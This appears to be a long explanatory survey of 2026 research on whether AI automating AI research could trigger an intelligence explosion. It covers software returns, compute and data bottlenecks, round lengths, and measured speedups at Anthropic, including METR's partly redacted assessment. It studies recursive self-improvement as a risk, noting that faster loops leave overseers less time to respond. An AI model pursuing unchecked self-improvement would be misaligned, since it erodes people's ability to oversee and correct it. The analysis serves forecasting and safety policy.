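A year of progress here means what better software and growing computing power together used to produce in a year, with each assumed to contribute half. Three years of progress from software alone would therefore require six years' worth of software improvements at the earlier rate.

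In a typical run, the acceleration is brief. If *r* starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. With a limit ten orders of magnitude away, this happens between five and six doublings into the total of 33. Each of the remaining 27 or so takes longer than the one before. Much of the three years' progress in such a run comes from the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Ten years' worth of progress usually requires both a distant limit and an *r* that stays high for most of the way there.

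The initial speedup is also uncertain. Part of the evidence is a survey of five researchers, who expected overall AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. When asked instead about separate sources of speedup, such as fewer bugs and better use of small experiments, the same researchers gave answers that implied an average of 14, nearly three times as high. Davidson and Houlden converted the two averages into speedups of 10 and 28 for software alone.

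They describe the model as "garbage in, garbage out" and put little faith in the exact numbers, but they defend the broader conclusion that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a new approach to AI. In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, and expects computing shortages to prevent a more dramatic explosion.

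### How efficient could learning become?

The distance to the limit is the most speculative of the three inputs. Davidson and Houlden start from the human brain, which shows that human learning efficiency is physically possible. They assume that the first AI able to take over all AI research would need about 10²⁸ operations to train. They estimate that a person learns with roughly 10,000 times less computation, so AI could gain four orders of magnitude just by matching human learning. The remaining 2 to 12 orders of magnitude come from ways AI might learn better than a human, such as using better data or learning algorithms.

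In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026), James Tillman, also a researcher at Forethought, questioned one such estimate, which applies Chinchilla scaling to the brain. By that rule, the human brain is far too large for the short time it spends learning, and the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

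The arithmetic is consistent. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so a bee-sized brain could learn for roughly 86,000 times as long with the same total computation. Twenty years of human learning would become 1.7 million years. But the rule comes from experiments on language models trained on text, and nobody has tested it on anything like a brain. A network that small might be unable to learn some things however long it trained, and it would need a source of more than a million years of useful experience.

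If the limit is closer than Davidson and Houlden assume, the largest explosions become much less likely. They equate one order of magnitude of efficiency with about a year of recent AI progress, so if software had room for only six orders of magnitude, it could deliver three years' worth of progress but not ten.

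## Experiments, data and the time each round takes

If AI took over the research at a company with a fixed supply of chips, thinking would suddenly become plentiful. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands of people. OpenAI has enough computing to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and models use roughly 500,000 tokens on work that takes a researcher a day. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing to run than today's models.

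The computing for experiments would not multiply in the same way. Researchers mostly test an idea by training a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of released models and 90% into experiments. The size of a software explosion depends on what thousands of times more thinking can achieve with the same number of chips.

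### More thinking, the same chips

Economists often describe such a mixture of inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it can be written as

speed of progress = [α × *K*^ρ + (1 − α) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, human or AI. Both inputs and the speed start at 1. The weight α (alpha) is the importance of compute at the start. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

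Epoch AI has used a ρ of −0.4, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7. The figure comes from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Suppose that the two inputs have equal weights and compute stays at 1. As labour grows, *L*^(−0.4) shrinks towards zero, so the labour term disappears from the brackets and only the compute term is left:

0.5^(−2.5) ≈ 5.7

Research could therefore never go more than about six times as fast, even with infinitely many AI researchers. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ.

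| Labour | ρ = −0.4 (elasticity 0.7) | ρ = −0.2 (elasticity 0.8) | ρ = 0 (elasticity 1) | ρ = 0.5 (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited | unlimited |

Small differences in ρ have little effect at the start of a software explosion but a very large effect later. With ten times the labour, the columns are still fairly close, but with 10,000 times the labour, the speed ranges from about 5 to 2,550.

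The maximum speedup also depends on the weight given to compute. When ρ is −0.4, the maximum is 2.8 times if compute accounts for two-thirds of research instead of half, and about 16 times if it accounts for one-third.

As in chip research, progress accelerates only while *r* times labour's current weight exceeds 1. With a ρ of −0.4, equal starting weights and a generous *r* of 3, that holds until labour has grown to 5.7 times its starting level. If AI multiplied the research workforce by 10,000 on its first day, labour's weight would drop to about 2%, and research would jump to roughly five times its old speed and then slow down.

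### Two answers from the same companies

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies. They relied on the fact that computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by using much more computing per researcher. If salaries double relative to the price of computing, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much computing per researcher, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much.

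Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, for the period from 2014 to 2024. They first estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers at 2.58. At that value, each could easily replace the other, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The other calculation measures computing by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest training runs. With this measure, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

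The two answers differ because the largest training runs grew so fast. A single arithmetic operation became far cheaper relative to a researcher's salary, and companies bought many more operations per researcher, as if computing were replacing their work. But a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a salary, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as they would if they could not do without such experiments.

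The data are not enough to determine which measure of computing is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The assumption also fixes the number of full-sized experiments a company can run, and the second calculation tries to measure the effect of that number. The 90% estimate for OpenAI implies nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training, although it counts training runs for unreleased models as experiments.

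The first result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Because that is below 1, a shortage of chips would in theory eventually stop the acceleration. With equal weights, though, that would happen only at a speedup of about 300 times, and other limits would probably stop it sooner.

An experiment would be more informative than another analysis of old budgets. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) suggests randomly assigning researchers different amounts of computing power. If teams with a tenth of the chips made nearly as much progress as the others, experimental compute would look much less important.

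### Getting more from each experiment

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gives many reasons to expect a high ceiling. One is that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, while a software explosion would change it by factors of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution, possibly because companies need time to invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. A factory might take years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

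His more specific replies are about ways to learn more from the same chips. A laboratory could run smaller experiments and extrapolate. With enough computing for ten full-sized training runs a year, it could instead run 1,000 experiments at 1% of full size, or 100,000 at 0.01%. Whitfill and Wu's model includes this possibility, but a fixed gain from small experiments doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. To affect that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from ever smaller tests.

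Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. It is unclear how far this can go, since a small test may miss an algorithm whose advantage appears only at large scale.

A laboratory could also choose its experiments better and stop the failures early. If one idea in twenty works, and better judgement raises this to one in five, the same chips produce four times as many successes. Even perfect judgement could only multiply successes by twenty.

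Better algorithms also help. If a model takes half as much computing to train, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic would answer that researchers need to test ideas on models near the frontier, and that frontier models improve at the same rate as the algorithms. Algorithms that made both the experiments and the largest training run twice as efficient would then not let the laboratory run any more near-frontier experiments than before.

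Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments cannot be essential, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing. The world could run fewer of these experiments than ten years earlier, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that progress does not strictly require full-sized tests. But it does not show that progress would continue with a fixed number of chips, because researchers could run many more small and medium-sized experiments as the supply of chips grew.

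The production function also treats AI systems that do research as more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If that is right, matching the best current staff would speed up progress as much as the manufacturing figure allows for unlimited superhuman labour. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they make a sixfold limit on the speedup hard to believe.

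Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. Because he derives this range from his judgement about the ceiling, it is not independent evidence for that judgement. He also accepts that compute could become a bottleneck after software has improved by a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

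### Thousands of similar agents

Having 20 million AI researchers is useful only if they can do 20 million useful things. Suppose a field has 1,000 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. A thousand researchers would cover about 632 of them, because many would pick the same ones. Ten thousand would cover practically all of them, so ten times the workforce would cover only 1.6 times as many ideas.

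The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects this kind of loss to dominate. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that AI will become central to AI research, but that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Copies of similar models tend to produce similar solutions, and people have to direct them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day.

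Lambert appeals to Amdahl's law, the arithmetic behind Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. If 95% of a job can be divided among *n* workers and the other 5% has to happen in sequence, then

speedup = 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/*n*)

Ten workers finish the job 6.9 times as fast, a hundred 17 times and ten thousand just under 20 times.

Lambert also doubts that AI will soon learn the work that cannot be divided. Agents already do well when they have one number to improve, such as a model's error on a test, but the best researchers combine many ideas into a single system without making it worse at something else. He says that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage after a model's main training, lies in the last 1–3% of performance. People will also still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing.

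Some of these frictions come from people supervising AI, so they would shrink if AI learned to supervise. Lambert predicts that AI models will soon have the same trouble finding enough useful tasks, but he gives little evidence that they will be as bad at it as people are. His case is more convincing for the next few years than for fully automated research.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) offers a version of the argument that still applies when no people are involved. In Jones's equation, each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible because no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to try something, see what happens and try again.

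AI research has such sequences too. The computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once but can't finish each one arbitrarily quickly. AI researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and put the pieces together. Trammell calls the tools that make this possible "parallelization technology", which includes software that coordinates teams of agents.

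Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growth of the AI workforce, the usual models are right. If they fall behind it but still improve faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. An *r* above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model.

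AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways. They can start with identical knowledge and share every result without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when they take over research. But their similarity is also a weakness. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI companies could eventually address this by training their models to think more differently from one another than people do.

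Trammell proposes a direct test in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time. The results would show at what group size agents start to repeat each other's work, and how much improving coordination helps.

### Where new training data would come from

AI also improves by learning from data, much of it produced by people. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can make up for this by training on problems whose answers a computer can check, but feedback in other subjects is slower, noisier or more expensive.

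Sceptics think the need to collect data will delay automated research as well as its applications. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), the former AI governance researcher Tom Reed argues that much of the necessary data does not exist. Experienced staff know how to run huge computing clusters or judge a research direction, but have never written down most of what they know. He expects that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting the data would take months, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Such delays could add several years.

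Companies can buy some of the missing expertise, and the largest already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. But Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI models, says his company depends on scarce specialists. For example, it needs people who are very good at attacking models in order to train models to resist malicious instructions. He warns that anyone who tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

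Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). He distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning which skills it shows. He is least worried about quantity, because better algorithms by definition get the same ability from less computing and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

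He takes data quality more seriously. Companies have improved their data by filtering out poor text and paying experts for good examples, but both methods stop working once AI is better than the experts. After that, AI would have to create better examples than any it had seen. It could do this by thinking longer about each one, or by practising on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Both would use scarce computing power.

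New discoveries would also make old data less relevant, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from many tutorials, discussions and programs, not just from the original paper. If AI invented a replacement, none of this material would exist for it. An AI that needs many more examples than a person does could match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. It could write the missing tutorials, but current models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text.

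Davidson therefore accepts that data would slow an explosion, but not that it would prevent one. Suppose successive steps would otherwise take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, each three-quarters as long as the last. If the extra work on data makes every step 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. Each step is still a quarter shorter than the one before, but the whole series takes six years instead of four. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time.

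The argument works only if the extra burden stays about the same at each step. If it grew by a third each time, the steps would stop getting shorter and progress would stop accelerating. Davidson gives two reasons to expect a constant burden: no new method starts with a ready-made library of training data, and AI could eventually learn to do without one. But nobody has measured how hard it is to produce training data far above human level.

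Davidson agrees with Reed that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, but they differ more about what happens afterwards. Davidson expects AI researchers to develop a method that learns as efficiently as people do, which could learn most other jobs from modest amounts of data. Four months of recordings from 1,000 people in the same job would contain over 300 years of experience. Sceptics doubt that a method developed on digital tasks would work as well in the physical world.

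Davidson points out that a learning method can transfer even when a skill does not. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but the training method behind AlphaZero worked for both. Self-driving cars are a less encouraging precedent, because safety limited how quickly developers could test them on real roads.

### How short can a round become?

Each round of self-improvement takes time, but the equations behind most models treat progress as continuous. In these models, improved software instantly makes AI researchers more productive, and they immediately improve the software again. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that whether a finite-time singularity is possible depends on it.

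Let *T* be the length of a round. Ord's singularity theorem states that capability becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds, *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + …, add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

The table compares two cases that both start with a capability of 1 and a first round of two years. In the middle column, each round takes half as long as the one before, as in the simplified Solomonoff example, but adds only 1 to capability. In the right-hand column, every round takes two years and doubles capability.

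| Years | Rounds halve in length, each adds 1 | Rounds stay at two years, each doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.75 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | infinite | 4 |
| 20 | – | 1,024 |

The case with the smaller gains reaches infinity because infinitely many rounds fit into four years. The doubling case never reaches infinity, since only ten rounds fit into 20 years and ten finite gains can't add up to an infinite one, even if each round multiplied capability by a million.

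If rounds can't become shorter than some minimum, even one second, there can be no singularity. Even if rounds shrink towards zero, they may not shrink fast enough to produce one. If they last one year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, and the total is still finite at any later date.

The minimum time per round still greatly affects how dangerous the growth is. If each round doubles capability and can't take less than three months, capability eventually grows 16-fold a year. With a minimum of one day, it grows a billionfold in a month, which would look like a singularity to people living through it, although neither case contains one.

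Ord compares loops of very different lengths. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, in seconds. Improving a model's main training takes months, and a successor to EUV lithography could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably find some improvements and then run out, because the model itself would not have changed.

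A long training run can slow research that is otherwise very fast. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at recent central estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In their calculation, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so the ninth takes only about 15 days. Training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, either training would have to become much shorter or each new model would have to include around six doublings.

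Laboratories could, to some extent, shorten training runs or improve models without retraining them from scratch. If training became four times as efficient, a laboratory could train an equally capable model in about three weeks instead of three months, or spend the full three months on a better one. It could also keep improving an existing model through post-training. Software that lets a model run on less computing power requires no retraining, and a laboratory can use it to run more AI researchers almost immediately. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much progress such methods allow.

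Ord expects an explosion to start at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, rounds would become shorter and the growth rate would rise. Once rounds could not get much shorter, growth would settle at a much faster exponential rate, then finally level off as AI approached the limits of its design or its resources. On this view, the models of self-sustaining acceleration describe only the period when rounds are shrinking.

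Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take. Growth rates alone would not be enough, because a process with fixed monthly rounds could grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and still never reach a singularity.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord said recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. He does not think this makes recursive self-improvement safe. Even a constant tenfold speedup would leave safety researchers, companies and governments a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

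## How strongly AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at leading companies for researchers to start measuring the strength of the feedback loop instead of guessing it. Published estimates of the speedup range from about 1.4-fold to 12-fold, largely because researchers measured different things. An engineer who writes eight times as much code may not do eight times as much research, and a laboratory that does research twice as fast may not improve its models twice as fast.

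### From code to faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. The multiple was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software, according to its August risk report, quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

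OpenAI's best-known figure, reported in July 2026, is that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI had become much more valuable to OpenAI's research. But the share must have started at 1% or less, and the increase does not measure how much research the AI completed.

Kwa estimated how much more research Anthropic's extra code represents. Suppose coding used to take up a share *h* of a researcher's time, and code output has grown by a factor of *M*. In the simplest model,

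increase in research per person = *M*^*h*

If researchers spent half their time coding, eight times as much code means about 2.8 (√8) times as much research. The increase is still between 2.7-fold and 2.9-fold if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so they must have become about 23 times as fast at it to produce eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so they need only have become five times as fast.

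The quality of the code matters more. AI may write longer programs to do the same thing, and researchers now make tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the estimated increase in research falls to about 2.1-fold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5-fold, though some colleagues at METR disagree with its assumptions.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, 2.8 times as much labour makes research 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. If better software and growing computing power each account for half of AI progress, as in Forethought's simulation, making only the software half 1.8 times as fast makes overall progress 1.4 times as fast.

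| Measure | Increase at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8-fold |
| Research per person | 2.8-fold |
| Speed of software research | 1.8-fold |
| Pace of AI progress | 1.4-fold |

Every row except the first is a rough estimate that assumes AI helps only with coding. If AI also made researchers 30% faster at everything else, research per person would rise 3.2-fold.

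Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that the share was 26%. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reported that it had been below 1% in February. Claude worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

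Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks collected from work logs, chat messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. Both copies could overestimate Claude's role in the same way. Even if the 26% is accurate, converting it into a speedup would require knowing how long people would have taken to do the same tasks.

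### What trials and surveys found

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on some tasks but not on others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

The AI models in the trial are now far out of date, and the developers had little experience with such tools. METR has not been able to measure the current effect in the same way because, as Kwa explains, too many developers now prefer to work with AI. That preference suggests the tools have improved, but it is weak evidence of how much, since the developers in 2025 also believed AI was helping them.

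In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains from AI of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. In March 2026, the median Anthropic employee reported a fourfold gain. By November, its staff were informally reporting gains of about 12-fold from internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

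### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use.

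METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based the published part of this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
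| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is an error.

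The estimate also depends on when the faster trend began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's own figures show growth rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86-fold) if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.28-fold) if it came with the next version, Opus 4.6. The second calculation covers only a short period, dominated by a single large jump in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points more than a model released two months earlier.

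METR used a longer period, which makes one jump less important, and also had scores for unreleased models. Adding those scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thinks that other factors contributed in late 2025. One may be the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that their scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method can therefore speed up progress without AI doing any of the research.

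Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

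Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities research. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

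Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup also rose during the year. In April it said the speedup was "well short" of twofold. In August it told the public that research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

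The difference matters because a doubling attributable to AI would meet a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, used the doubling to estimate how much research labour had grown. If computing grows no faster than before, software progress must have become two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If experiments and labour matter equally, research labour must have grown by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raised the estimate to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

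A ninefold gain in labour is far above Kwa's 2.8-fold figure, which would make progress only 1.4 times as fast. Some of the gap may be real, because Kwa's figure is several months older and counts only help with coding. But Cotra's calculation squares the estimated speedup, which magnifies any error in it. If software progress were 1.8 times as fast instead of 3 times, the required gain in labour would fall from ninefold to about threefold.

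### Fifteen per cent per point

Even a tenfold gain for researchers would not prove that AI progress can keep accelerating by itself. For that, the strength of the feedback loop has to exceed 1. This strength is *r* times the effect of efficiency on capability times the effect of capability on research effort. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated how close the loop was to this threshold.

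Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, based on threefold yearly growth in both efficiency and effort. They measure capability in ECI points. In Epoch AI's data, models trained with twice as much computing power score about 4.5 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They therefore use an elasticity of 6.5, since 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5.

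When *r* is 1, it takes twice as much research effort to double efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, the resulting 4.5 points must therefore double research effort again:

required gain per point = 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

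To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI did not speed up engineers at all at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported:

actual gain per point = ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 9%

The strength of the loop is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.56. The loop would have to become nearly twice as strong to sustain acceleration.

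The next table changes one or two of the inputs at a time. The tenfold growth in efficiency is Epoch AI's central guess.

| Inputs | Gain needed per point | Actual gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year (*r* = 2.1) | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold and effort 5-fold (*r* = 1.4) | 11% | 9% | 0.8 |
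| Labour has a weight of 0.55 in research | 15% | 5% | 0.3 |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.3 |

The faster growth in efficiency pushes the loop past the threshold, while more cautious assumptions about productivity put it well below. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they apply it to all research even though it is a gain in human work. Using that figure and applying it so broadly both make the loop look stronger. Their assumption about efficiency could be too high or too low. If many new algorithms help only when run with more computing, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better software alone will add fewer points than the calculation assumes.

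The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent models may help more per point. Anthropic's staff now report a 12-fold gain. If that had come with the same 16 points, it would amount to 15.5% a point, just over the threshold, but the newest internal models score higher than Opus 4.8. At 29 points a year, capability would have risen by about 17 points in the seven months after March, while the reported gain rose from fourfold to 12-fold, or 6.5% a point. The comparison is crude, because Anthropic's scores don't match the public ECI exactly and the two reports used different methods.

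Better data could quickly change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. An easier option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

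Measuring capability is getting harder too. METR warns that AI models are close to the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a separate study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### How progress can double without exploding

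A loop below the threshold can still make progress permanently faster. Suppose that growth in staff and chips alone would produce progress at a pace of *g*. If the loop has a strength of *k*, that progress lets AI contribute another *k* × *g*, which in turn adds *k*² × *g*, and so on:

total pace = *g* × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *g* ÷ (1 − *k*)

| Strength of the loop (*k*) | Eventual pace compared with no help from AI |
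|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

A loop half as strong as the threshold is therefore enough to double the pace permanently, although progress in this model would gradually slow if staff and chips stopped growing. METR's finding fits well with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, even though the two seem to point to opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion.

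A stronger loop could also explain the doubling. The pace takes time to settle, so a loop above the threshold could have doubled it by now and be about to raise it further. To distinguish the two cases, someone would have to hold staff and chips fixed and see whether the pace kept rising. No leading company is likely to try this voluntarily, since its competitors would keep buying chips.

Companies have also moved computing from other uses to AI agents, which can raise the pace only for a while. If OpenAI's internal coding took 0.1% of its research computing before the 100-fold increase, it takes 10% now, and that share can grow at most tenfold. After that, the number of agents can grow only as fast as the company gets more chips or reduces the computing each agent needs.

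### Two forecasts from different evidence

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the science fiction writer and technology forecaster Naam (2026) estimated in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to keep improving very rapidly, but argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that real research is harder than benchmarks make it seem.

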